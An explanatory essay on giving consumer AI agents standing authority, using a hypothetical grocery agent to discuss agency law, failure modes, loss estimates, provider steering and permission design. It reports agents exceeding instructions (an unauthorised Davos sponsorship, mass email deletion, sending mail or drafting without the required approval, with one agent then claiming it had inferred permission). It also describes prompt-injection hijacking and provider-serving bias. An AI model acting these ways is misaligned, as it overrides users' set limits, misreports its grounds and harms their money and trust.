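# Norms and user protections for AI agents with standing authority

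## What it means to give an AI agent standing authority

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as sending mail or buying goods, to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot can recommend a flight, while an agent can also book and pay for it. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley, uses agents to pay for parking tickets and to text friends and restaurants, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

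The words "agent" and "principal" come from law, where they have a narrower meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship that arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Software does not qualify as an agent under the legal definition. Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, excludes machines and computer programs even when they serve as intermediaries, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, takes the same view. A household that hands its shopping to a program therefore has an agent only in the engineer's sense, and the program owes it no legal duty. Lawyers still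 find agency rules useful for working out what to ask. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's guide to purchases by AI agents, notes that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems, but still uses them to frame the question of what a consumer authorised.

### From one errand to a standing instruction

Standing authority is permission to act repeatedly over a period without fresh approval for each action. A principal grants it by telling an agent to "reorder groceries every week", which covers an open series of orders that the principal hasn't seen when making the request. "Buy this ticket" authorizes only a single purchase, which the principal can check once it is done.

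Standing authority has a close parallel in the law of human agents. The California Department of Real Estate distinguishes special agents, who usually include real estate brokers, from general agents, who need no additional authorisation for each transaction. A special agent may also carry out several transactions, but the manager of a company's branch is a general agent because the service is continuous.

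Every grant of authority has a scope, which is the set of actions, data, amounts and dates it covers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for AI agents, says that a scope can attach to an action (deleting a document), a resource (medical data) or both (editing a budget report), and that resources are easier to restrict than actions. That seems right, because an engineer can block access to a mailbox, but nobody can list everything an agent might do once it has access.

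*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts the idea in mathematical form. If A is the set of actions open to the agent at some moment, the actions it may take alone are

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

where ∧ means "and", and the four Greek letters stand for semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions. Roughly: the action fits what the request meant, the agent has good enough grounds for it, the agent has followed the required steps, and the rules of the institution allow it. Inside D the agent acts. At the edge it must ask, and outside it must pass the matter upward or do nothing. Since software usually has to guess whether such conditions hold, the paper adds a version in which a more serious action demands more confidence. An agent could then reorder oats on a fair guess but would need near-certainty before closing an account.

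Most of what an agent does under standing authority goes unseen. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) observe in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that ordinary authorisation software is designed on the assumption that a person is present when a transaction starts. An agent that runs on a schedule starts with no one present to judge whether it is a good time to act.

Circumstances also change after the grant. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent's actual authority ends once events occur from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A housekeeper who sees the family leave for a month abroad knows to stop buying milk, but a program with a working login may keep buying it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists outside changes that can disrupt a long task, including a revised or cancelled request,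 a jump in the price of a resource and the arrival of more urgent work, and concludes that a fixed plan is not enough. Kaul and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the long-lived grant does not itself authorize any action. Before each run, the system fetches the owner's current rules and issues a short-lived permission under them, so a rule changed on Tuesday applies to Wednesday's run. They have yet to publish test results, and the design helps only if the owner remembers to change the rule.

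Access also tends to accumulate. A principal might give the agent access to a mailbox in March, a calendar in April and a payment card in May, each for a sensible reason, without ever considering the three together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want organisations to check the aggregate effect of many separate permissions. The combination can matter more than the individual permissions. Many shops send password-reset links by email, for example, so an agent that can read a mailbox may be able to get into accounts that nobody meant to give it. Agents can also create further agents to help with a task, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that they can create more than any principal could review.

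Some agents carry memory from one run to the next. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Artificial Id* that corrupted state and unintended behaviour can persist across tasks in such systems. This is plausible, but his experiment, on a twenty-parameter controller in a simulated Petri dish, did not test it.

An agent with a standing task keeps reading material written by strangers. An agent that buys one ticket is exposed to a few web pages, while one that watches a mailbox for three months is exposed to everyone who has the address. Any of them could attempt prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, message or file to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

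### The household grocery agent

For example, a household might give an agent standing authority over its groceries for three months. The agent may read one mailbox, because order confirmations and delivery notices arrive there and family members write to it when the rice runs out. It may reorder groceries from two shops and spend up to $80 a week in total.

In an ordinary week, the agent reads the new mail and finds last week's receipt and a request for oats. It compares both with past orders and places a $63 order with whichever shop has everything in stock, and nobody looks at the order until the groceries arrive.

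*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a fuller list of what a standing grant can contain, and it sorts actions into those the principal permits, those the principal prohibits and those the principal has left unspecified. Set against part of that list, the household's one-sentence instruction has gaps:

| Element of the grant | What the household decided | What it left unspecified |
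|---|---|---|
| Resources | One mailbox, two shop accounts | Whether the agent may keep copies of the mail |
| Actions | Read mail, reorder groceries | Substitutes, new products, changes of delivery address |
| Value limit | $80 a week | Whether delivery fees count, whether unspent money carries over |
| Human approval | None required within the limits | What the agent should do at the edge of them |
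| Passing authority on | Nothing | Whether the agent may hand part of the work to another agent |
| Period | Three months | Whether a long absence suspends it |

If the spending limit holds, the household can lose at most about $1,040 through grocery orders (thirteen weeks at $80), but there is no comparable figure for what it could lose through the mailbox.

*Delegation Rights (2026)*, a paper on the right to use such proxies, holds that authorisation should be explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, so that permission for one job does not become a general licence to act inside an account. The household's grocery grant defines its task and period well, but it is not explicit enough to meet this standard. Most plain-language instructions would fall short in the same way, because people rarely think about a change of delivery address until one happens.

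### Express, implied and apparent authority

Nobody could write instructions that cover every situation, and human principals never have. The law deals with the gaps by recognising implied authority, which an agent has without anyone stating it.

Express authority covers what the principal stated. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for a particular show at up to $400 each. Implied authority covers the decisions the agent must make to carry out the stated task. The firm's example is a request for the "regular grocery order every Sunday", which leaves the agent some discretion. In the invented household, the agent has implied authority to choose a delivery slot, because the shop will not complete an order without one.

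Both are forms of actual authority, which under the American Law Institute's test depends on whether the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal had conveyed, that the principal wanted the act done. A principal's carelessness can be enough to create it. The California Supreme Court has read the state's Civil Code as including in implied authority whatever authority a principal "by want of ordinary care" lets the agent believe it has. The test suits a steward or a branch manager, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a program, since someone would first have to decide what counts as a program's reasonable belief.

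Apparent authority is authority that outsiders may reasonably infer from the principal's conduct, whatever the agent was actually told. According to H2O's *Apparent Authority*, a page from an open law casebook, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and either belief must be traceable to something the principal did. Suppose the household writes to a shop that an assistant now places its orders. In the second month, it withdraws the assistant's authority without telling the shop, and the assistant places another order. With a human assistant, the shop could still rely on the letter, because the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the shop can no longer reasonably believe the assistant is authorized.

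However, the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says that such a relationship can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. If the grocery agent contacted a third shop and said it was buying for the household, that statement alone would not create the relationship. These rules may not settle who pays for a disputed order, which also depends on payment law.

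### Four ways a delegation fails

**The agent goes beyond what the principal intended.** In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent built on Tasklet to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated. By morning it had secured a place but, according to The Star, had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), against his original instructions. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly €4,000 just to attend.

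CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* rounds the price to $30,000 and adds a comment from Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in that explanation, but it may well be correct. Neither article quotes Heyneman's message. Instructions to get the slot and to keep costs down conflict if the slot is for sale.

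Although this was a single errand, it went wrong in the way standing authority does, through a long run of steps with nobody watching. It also shows the weakness of relying on a spending limit, because the agent paid for nothing and its messages alone led to a demand for money. An $80 weekly cap at two shops would not stop a grocery agent with permission to send mail from accepting a $300 subscription somewhere else. The household's agent can only read mail, and that restriction protects the household more than the cap does.

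Kaul and colleagues describe this kind of failure as an action that passes the receiving site's access checks but falls outside what the owner intended. Access controls test whether the action is valid, but they cannot directly test whether the owner intended it.

**The agent makes a mistake.** The principal wanted the action, but the agent did it badly. The Star reported in March 2026 that in a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent then in preview, permanently corrupted a file it was supposed to edit. In another case from the same article, Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousands. Whether that was a mistake or an excess of authority depends on whether "organise" included deleting. In the grocery case, a mistake would be buying twelve bags of onions when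 the family wanted twelve onions, quite possibly for less than $80.

**Someone hijacks the agent.** An outsider can take over the agent's decisions even when the grant is perfectly worded and the software is competent. Bretton Auerbach, founder of a New York startup, gave CBS News the hypothetical example of a phishing site that displays a bold instruction to paste in a card number, which an agent might obey. Tomašev and colleagues connect this danger to the confused deputy, an older problem in computer security in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. Because the credentials are genuine, the order looks normal to the shop. If a forged delivery notice in the household's mailbox convinced the agent that the family had moved, the agent would send the next $80 of groceries to the forger's address.

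**The agent serves its provider's interest.** CBS News describes Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which can track prices and complete purchases on Amazon, and Walmart's assistant Sparky, which helps customers find and order products. The article reports no case of either assistant steering a customer badly, but the company that supplies each assistant also profits from the sale. A human agent in that position would owe a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in the principal's interest without undisclosed conflicts. Under the American Law Institute's rules, such an agent may not use the position to take a material benefit from a third party, or deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, unless the principal consents after the agent discloses the material facts.

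According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they cite experiments in which models behaved deceptively. A provider's commercial motive can still affect an agent without such an agenda, for example through a rule for ranking search results. If one of the household's two shops supplied the agent, the agent could choose that shop's own brand every week at a dollar more per item. The total would stay under $80, the family would eat all the food, and the receipts would look ordinary.

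## Deciding which tasks to hand over, and to whose agent

Any of these failures can do more harm in some tasks than in others. An agent that misreads a date can waste a month's pay when booking flights, but only a few dollars when reordering oats. Since every agent on sale makes mistakes, a principal has the most control when choosing which tasks to hand over and which company's agent will do them.

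### Four questions to ask about a task

A household can sort most tasks by asking whether anyone can undo the action, whether outsiders will see it, whether the result is easy to check, and how large the worst loss could be.

Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email and deleting a database as irreversible, and drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible. An agent can therefore do much of the work in a risky task if a person takes the last step. When an agent has standing authority, the time allowed for undoing an action also matters. A shop might let customers cancel an order until midnight, but that doesn't help a household that first looks at the order when the bags arrive.

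Outsiders matter because they may rely on what the agent does, or think differently of the principal because of it. The Davos organisers relied on an agent's messages and then demanded payment. A grocery order also reaches an outsider, but it doesn't change what the shop thinks of the family. An email to a child's teacher can affect the teacher's opinion, and a second email retracting the first only partly repairs the harm.

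A household can easily check a delivery against a list, but properly checking an agent's choice of home insurance means repeating the search. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition". They would delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and would break up anything too subjective, costly or complex to verify until each piece can be verified. The household could ask for three quotes for identical cover and pick one itself, instead of asking the agent for the best policy.

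The worst loss differs from the likely loss. For the grocery agent, the worst loss is $1,040 in orders over three months, plus whatever harm someone could do with access to the mailbox. If nobody can estimate part of the loss in dollars, the household should narrow the agent's access before going further.

A task that gets good answers to all four questions suits standing authority. If the last step is irreversible or reaches an outsider who will care about it, the agent can prepare the work and a person can finish it. If the worst loss is more than the household could bear, a person should approve the action every time, however well the agent has done before. Here is how some ordinary tasks come out:

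| Task | Can anyone undo it? | Do outsiders see it? | Can the household check it? | Worst loss | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder groceries | Partly | Only the shop | Yes, against a list | $80 a week | Standing authority with a cap |
| Sort mail into folders | Yes | No | Yes | A message missed for a while | Standing authority without power to delete |
| Reply to a child's school | No | Yes | Only before sending | Hard to price | Agent drafts, parent sends |
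| Buy a $600 washing machine with free returns | Yes, for a few weeks | Only the shop | Yes | $600 if nobody notices in time | Agent chooses, parent approves |
| Book a $2,000 non-refundable holiday | No | Only the seller | Only before payment | $2,000 | Agent searches, parent pays |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, February 2026) ties standing permission to two of these traits, criticality and reversibility. An agent can hold what the paper calls default standing permissions for routine work that would do little harm if it failed and is easy to reverse. The agent must also have some evidence that it is trustworthy, such as a current safety certification or a reputation score above some threshold. In high-stakes fields such as health care, the paper proposes giving access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate.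 Between these two arrangements is graduated authority, in which an agent with little reputation works under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, and one with a strong reputation works with little interference.

The paper proposing this framework reports no trial of it. The framework is designed mainly for markets in which agents hire other agents, so a household may not find a reputation score to consult. The paper also notes that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Similarly, a year of correct grocery orders is weak evidence that a household's agent can book a holiday.

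Their list of eleven task characteristics includes verifiability and subjectivity but not visibility to outsiders, which some recent evidence suggests users care about a good deal.

### What users object to

The evidence comes from a small experiment of July 2026. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday jobs to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can send mail, write files and run commands. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. Each session took about 45 minutes and used made-up documents and a test email account. After each job the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The average scores on three of them were:

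| Job | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing files | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

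The students wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for each of the other four jobs, and they trusted OpenClaw significantly less with it than with three of them. All twenty commented that OpenClaw had sent the message without asking, and eighteen said they had wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation. They conclude that dissatisfaction followed unauthorised action more than wrong output. In a milder case from the scheduling job, OpenClaw saved a file that the students hadn't asked for, and eight of them wrote that this surprised them.

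That conclusion calls for caution. The email had the lowest success score of the five jobs, so part of the unease may have been about the writing after all. The study had no scale for regret, and the 4.65 measures a wish for confirmation. "Unauthorised" is also too strong, because the job was to draft the email and send it, which gave the agent express authority in the terms of agency law. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the message and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The students seem to have wanted to read the email before it was sent, which makes sense, because they gave the instruction before there was any text to read.

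The paper's further claim, that irreversibility and visibility matter more than stakes, has less support. In the high-stakes job, the assignment check, the agent only identified a file, and the student could verify the answer before acting on it. The researchers concede that the two jobs differ in several ways and that their design can't separate the effects of these differences. Every student also did the jobs in the same order, with a single agent, in a version that sends mail without showing it first.

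The study still supports a modest rule that the agent can prepare almost anything, but a person should take the final step when that step reaches someone else. It can't show whether the students would still want to be asked in the twelfth week of a standing arrangement. But few people seem to want to give up control completely. Of 64 students who answered the recruitment survey, 6% preferred full delegation, 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system, and 33% preferred mostly manual control.

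People are also less willing to hand over expensive purchases. American Express announced in October 2026 that 52% of the US consumers it surveyed would feel comfortable letting an AI agent buy everyday, low-cost items such as groceries, but only 15% would for high-value items such as electronics and appliances. Teneo, an advisory firm, surveyed an online panel of 2,005 adults in August. All of them had bought something online at least three times in the previous six months, so the survey leaves out people who rarely shop online and may well be warier.

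American Express has a commercial interest in the answer. It offers software for developers of shopping agents, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had pledged to protect users from erroneous transactions by agents registered with it. The survey results came in a press release for a guide that urges merchants to prepare for such agents. The company would presumably like the numbers to be high, so the 15% is the more informative of the two. Survey respondents may also do less than they say they would. According to EMARKETER's *American Express outlines agentic ambition in 2026 shareholder letter*, OpenAI had to scale back Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's purchasing feature, because consumers didn't engage with it.

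Price is only a rough guide to risk, because an expensive item such as an unopened television is often easier to return than a cheap one such as a chicken.

### What an average loss hides

A household can make the comparison more exact by estimating the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions of the same arrangement:

expected loss = number of purchases × price × chance of an error × share of the price lost

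As an example with invented figures, suppose the grocery agent places 13 orders of $80 each, with a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. The household loses 30% of the cost of a wrong order and recovers the rest through refunds or by eating the food anyway. The same agent also books one non-refundable holiday for $2,000, with the same chance of error.

Groceries: 13 × $80 × 0.02 × 0.30 = $6.24

Holiday: 1 × $2,000 × 0.02 × 1.00 = $40.00

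On this measure, the holiday is more than six times as risky as three months of groceries, although it costs only about twice as much and gives the agent one chance to go wrong instead of thirteen.

The figures are most useful when compared with the cost of asking a person first. If a family member checks each purchase and catches every error, checking saves 48 cents on a grocery order and $40 on the holiday. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, a two-minute check costs about 67 cents. It is therefore slightly cheaper to let the groceries go through unchecked, but the holiday is well worth checking. The agent can still save hours by searching for the holiday, with the parent approving the final purchase.

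The $40 holiday loss is an average over ninety-eight households in a hundred that lose nothing and two that lose $2,000. With the groceries, there is about a 23% chance of at least one wrong order in thirteen weeks, and each wrong order costs $24. A family that could easily absorb a $24 loss but would have to borrow to replace $2,000 should pay more attention to the difference between those two losses than to the two averages.

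An average also doesn't show whether errors occur together. The 23% assumes that each order goes wrong independently of the others, which is doubtful under a standing instruction, because an agent that misunderstands "the usual rice" in the first week will probably misunderstand it in the second. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all thirteen orders are wrong and a 98% chance that none is. The expected loss is still $6.24, but the unlucky household now loses $312. Someone who checked the first delivery would catch the mistake before the other twelve, so it is worth approving the first order or two even if nobody will review the rest.

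The 2% is hard to estimate. An agent that gets one order in ten wrong still has about a 25% chance of completing thirteen orders without a mistake, so thirteen perfect orders don't show a family that its agent is very reliable. The formula also counts only the price of the purchases, which leaves out harms such as a stranger reading the family's mail.

### Choosing whose agent to use

An error rate doesn't include losses caused by an agent that works as its supplier designed it. For example, the shop-supplied grocery agent favours the shop's own brand, which costs a dollar more per item. A household that buys fifteen such items a week would overpay by $195 over thirteen weeks, about thirty times its expected loss from mistakes. Which provider the household chooses may therefore matter more than which tasks it hands over.

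The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), discusses the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" in its March 2026 research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*. An agent might steer people towards products that suit them less well but are more profitable for a business, especially if its designers optimise it for sales or engagement. The CMA adds that closer and more persistent personalisation could make steering harder to see. That is plausible, because each family sees only its own agent's choices and can't easily compare them with other families', as shoppers can when they all see the same shelf.

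One obvious way to steer an agent's choices is to pay the platform that runs it. An article in The National Law Review describes a hypothetical consumer who asks for the best available mortgage. The agent applies for a more expensive one, because the platform earns a referral fee from the company offering it. Paid placement is old, but shoppers can scroll past the sponsored results on a search page. An agent that completes the purchase may never show them the alternatives.

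Amazon's shopping agent shows how the incentive arises in a real product. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes Buy for Me, a feature Amazon introduced in April 2025 that lets shoppers buy goods from other websites without leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products based on the user's shopping history. The feature gives shoppers more choice, but it also gives Amazon a reason to capture data on purchases from its competitors and to favour its advertisers. The brief reports no instance of such favouritism, but it objects that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

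An agent that earns no commission can still serve its user badly if it searches only a few sellers. The CMA includes this risk in a worked example of a personal shopping and finance agent, where the provider fails to explain that the agent has access to only certain data or makes only limited searches. A household comparing agents should ask which shops each one can search as well as who pays for it. A subscription paid by the user removes one reason to steer the user toward particular sellers, though the provider may have other sources of income.

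Lock-in increases the longer a household uses an agent. After three months, the grocery agent has learned which yoghurt the children refuse and which delivery slot works. If the provider won't export that record, a household that switches must teach a new agent from the beginning. The CMA warns that closed systems could make it difficult to move data, preferences or an agent's memory, and that this would weaken competition. Asking about export is easier on the first day, when the household can still leave without losing anything.

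Over-reliance also grows slowly. The CMA suggests that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to notice errors or choices that don't match their preferences. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (Bartholomew and Becher, 2026) goes further, arguing that shopping cultivates habits of evaluation and judgment that matter throughout society. It is unclear how much judgment people gain from routine purchases such as oats, but a person who hasn't looked at a price in a year will be slow to notice an overcharge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that organisations should sometimes give people work that an agent could have done, to keep up their skills. A household might place one order a month by hand, which would also give it an independent price to compare with the agent's.

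The CMA's paper is forward-looking and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It describes current deployments as mostly limited and cautious, and it gives weight to the benefits. Many people lack the time and confidence to compare tariffs and switch suppliers, and an agent could do both for them continuously. A family that has overpaid for broadband for six years might be better off with a slightly biased agent than with none.

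### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to remove the conflict of interest instead of leaving users to watch for it. They accept that disclosure has some value, but only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. Consumers who use an agent may never see the options it passed over. The paper therefore proposes making the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents fiduciaries, owing users a duty of loyalty within the delegated task.

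The duty would fall on companies, which, unlike software, have assets to pay a judgment. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect courts to impose this duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions, so they want Congress to create it by statute. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a US law that makes an entity a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would initially apply in sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe duties to patients and clients.

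It would contain at least four obligations. A company would have to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent. It could not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests, for example by booking an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. It could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. It would also need the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, a requirement that would write part of the task-choice procedure into law.

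Bartholomew and Becher, both law professors, offer a looser set of tools and put more weight on timing. They want the law to shape automated shopping while companies are still building it. Possible safeguards include independent audits, "algorithmic nutrition labels", data portability, protection against self-dealing and an off switch for the user, according to The National Law Review's report on a podcast with Bartholomew. He also suggests periodic reviews or expiry dates for new rules, which is sensible because nobody knows how people will use these agents in five years.

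These measures would cost money, and Genasci Smith and colleagues don't estimate how much. A provider that gave up commissions and the commercial use of shopping data would probably charge its users instead. If it charged $5 a month, the grocery household would pay $15 over three months to avoid a possible $195 loss from steering, which is worthwhile only if its present agent steers. Audits have fixed costs, so they would burden small providers most, including some that might compete with the large platforms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that expensive verification could make safety a luxury good, and they want a minimum standard of reliability for everyone.

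The CMA also says that sweeping regulation could stunt growth and that existing consumer law already covers agents. In its view, a business is probably breaking the law if its agent steers or misleads people in ways that harm them economically, and it has issued a guide for businesses on how to comply. A new duty might therefore add less in Britain than in the United States, where Genasci Smith and colleagues find no comprehensive federal law on AI agents.

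Enforcement is a harder problem than cost. A household that has lost $195 won't hire a lawyer and probably doesn't know it has lost anything. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits alone would fail for this reason. Among other measures, they want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, when an agent causes financial damage, acts without authority or departs badly from its instructions. That would catch the agent that deletes a mailbox, but companies are unlikely to report an extra dollar spent on a jar of sauce.

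Independent audits look better suited to detecting steering. An auditor could give an agent the same shopping list a thousand times, with and without a commission on one brand, and compare the baskets. No single family could detect a small bias that way. The provider would have to grant access, though, and the result might not hold after the next software update. Labels cost less, but they only work if somebody reads them and has an alternative, a weakness that Genasci Smith and colleagues see in all disclosure. An off switch is the easiest safeguard to verify, because the user can see whether the orders stop. However, it only helps customers who suspect a problem, and those who are steered skillfully have no reason to suspect one.

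It can also be unclear what a user's best interest is. One parent wants the cheapest basket, the other wants less sugar and would rather support the smaller shop, and the agent serves both. Genasci Smith and colleagues address a related worry, that duties to users could conflict with duties to shareholders, by pointing out that health care and finance already manage such conflicts. But doctors and financial advisers can also draw on professional standards for good service, which grocery shopping lacks.

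A regulator could avoid some of the difficulty by asking only whether the agent would have made the same choice if the provider had earned nothing from it. This test does not require anyone to decide what is best for the family, but it works best when the instruction is specific. If the household had asked for the cheapest brown rice of any brand, an auditor could compare the receipt with the prices in both shops that day. But the household asked the agent to "reorder groceries", and almost any basket under $80 fits that description.

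## Setting permissions that a user can understand and change

The instruction "Reorder groceries" states what a household wants but hardly limits what an agent may do. To set limits, the household has to state a permission in a form that software can apply. The ways of doing this differ in how much work they require from the household and which mistakes they fail to prevent.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that deal with permissions for individual users and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They left out systems whose maker applies one rule to everybody, because people want different things. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would be too strict for the customer of a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

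The taxonomy separates how the user states a permission, how the system turns that statement into an internal rule, and how it checks the agent's actions against the rule. Six of the 21 systems let users state permissions in plain language, five offer a fixed menu, three use security labels such as "public" and "private", two accept structured rules, and one lets users write their own code. (One system is counted twice.) The remaining five take no input from the user and predict the permission from the context. Among the commercial agents, four use fixed menus, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave users no permissions to set.

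The household's $80 limit comes out differently under four of these approaches:

| Way of stating it | What the household does | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Picks "always allow" for placing orders | Place any order of any size |
| Rules for each tool | Allows the ordering tool at two shops, for totals up to $80 | Place any number of orders, each up to $80 |
| Plain language turned into rules | Types a sentence and checks the rule that software writes from it | Whatever the rule allows, which may be more than the sentence meant |
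| Prediction from past choices | Answers the first few requests | Whatever the software expects the household to approve |

### Fixed menus

A fixed menu takes a few seconds to use and needs no explanation. The Claude chatbot, for example, offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. But a single choice has to cover very different actions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a menu of this kind on people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on. The third group first chose "allow",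 "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the excess actions, while those who judged every action blocked about 60%. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent made a request. In this group, 148 excess actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them when the agent asked. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

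The menu's coarse categories explain some of this. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride that the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested, so "allow" permitted too much and "never" would have stopped the ride. But coarseness can't explain all of it. Every action involving private information was excessive, so "never" would have had no downside for the participants, yet only 10 of 35 chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that all of these actions would be excessive.

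The session lasted about eleven minutes and involved no real money, so people may behave differently with their own accounts. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. The study can't show why people with rules approved more of the requests they saw. But it gives households good reason not to treat "ask" as a safe middle setting, because "ask" only postpones the decision.

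A menu can also mislead users about what the software does. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. When they questioned it, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's maker. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only stricter setting was to block the tool altogether.

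### Rules for each tool

Here, a tool is an operation that an agent can call, such as "place order" or "send email". AgentScope's permission system, part of a toolkit for building agents, lets developers allow, deny or require confirmation for particular tools and commands. Progent, a research system discussed by Yan and by Michael and Roesner, can also apply conditions to the values an agent passes to a tool. For example, a rule could allow an order only if it is from a named shop and below a certain total.

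This precision requires more effort from the user. Someone has to learn the rule format and know what each tool does, which is reasonable to expect of a programmer but not of most families. Tool names and descriptions don't always make the consequences clear, either. Yan built software that sorts tools by consequence, so a user could write one rule for "delete something" instead of one for every tool that deletes. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels for what a tool does matched human labels exactly in 69% of cases. In a simulation of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

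Even a correct rule can fail if it is applied to each call separately. Three $79 orders on the same Monday would each pass an $80 test. A weekly limit needs a running total across both shops, and a user who writes "maximum $80" beside the ordering tool may not notice that there is no running total.

AgentScope reduces the number of rules users have to write by suggesting one when it asks for approval. If the user accepts the rule, later identical calls run without asking. This works well for reading a file, since reading it twice does no harm, but an identical grocery call the next morning would place a duplicate order without the user's approval.

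### Plain language turned into rules

Most people would rather describe a permission in everyday language than write a formal rule. In *AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling agents' access, a user can type a request to let the agent see the calendar for July. A language model then drafts a formal permission, which the user reviews and can edit before it takes effect.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent translated 607 written policies into formal rules for about three cents each, compared with roughly $11 for a software engineer to write one. The software accepted every translation on the first or second attempt. However, this shows only that a computer can read the rules, and the software could still accept a rule that allows $800 a week when the written policy said $80.

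*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two tests for a correct translation. Coverage means every requirement in the original has a rule, and faithfulness means every rule has a requirement to justify it. A translation of the grocery instruction that dropped the end date would fail coverage, and one that let the agent send mail would fail faithfulness. To check faithfulness, the researchers ask a language model that hasn't seen the original sentence to describe a rule in plain words, then compare the description with the original. This would suit a household well, because the parents could read the description instead of the code.

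The check has to catch errors that look harmless. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a similar method on 120 rules with a planted error, in which the rule names something broader than the original sentence does, such as a whole patient record instead of one item in it. In the grocery example, the same kind of error would change "read our order confirmations" to "read our mail". A parent could easily miss it, since the agent does need to read some mail.

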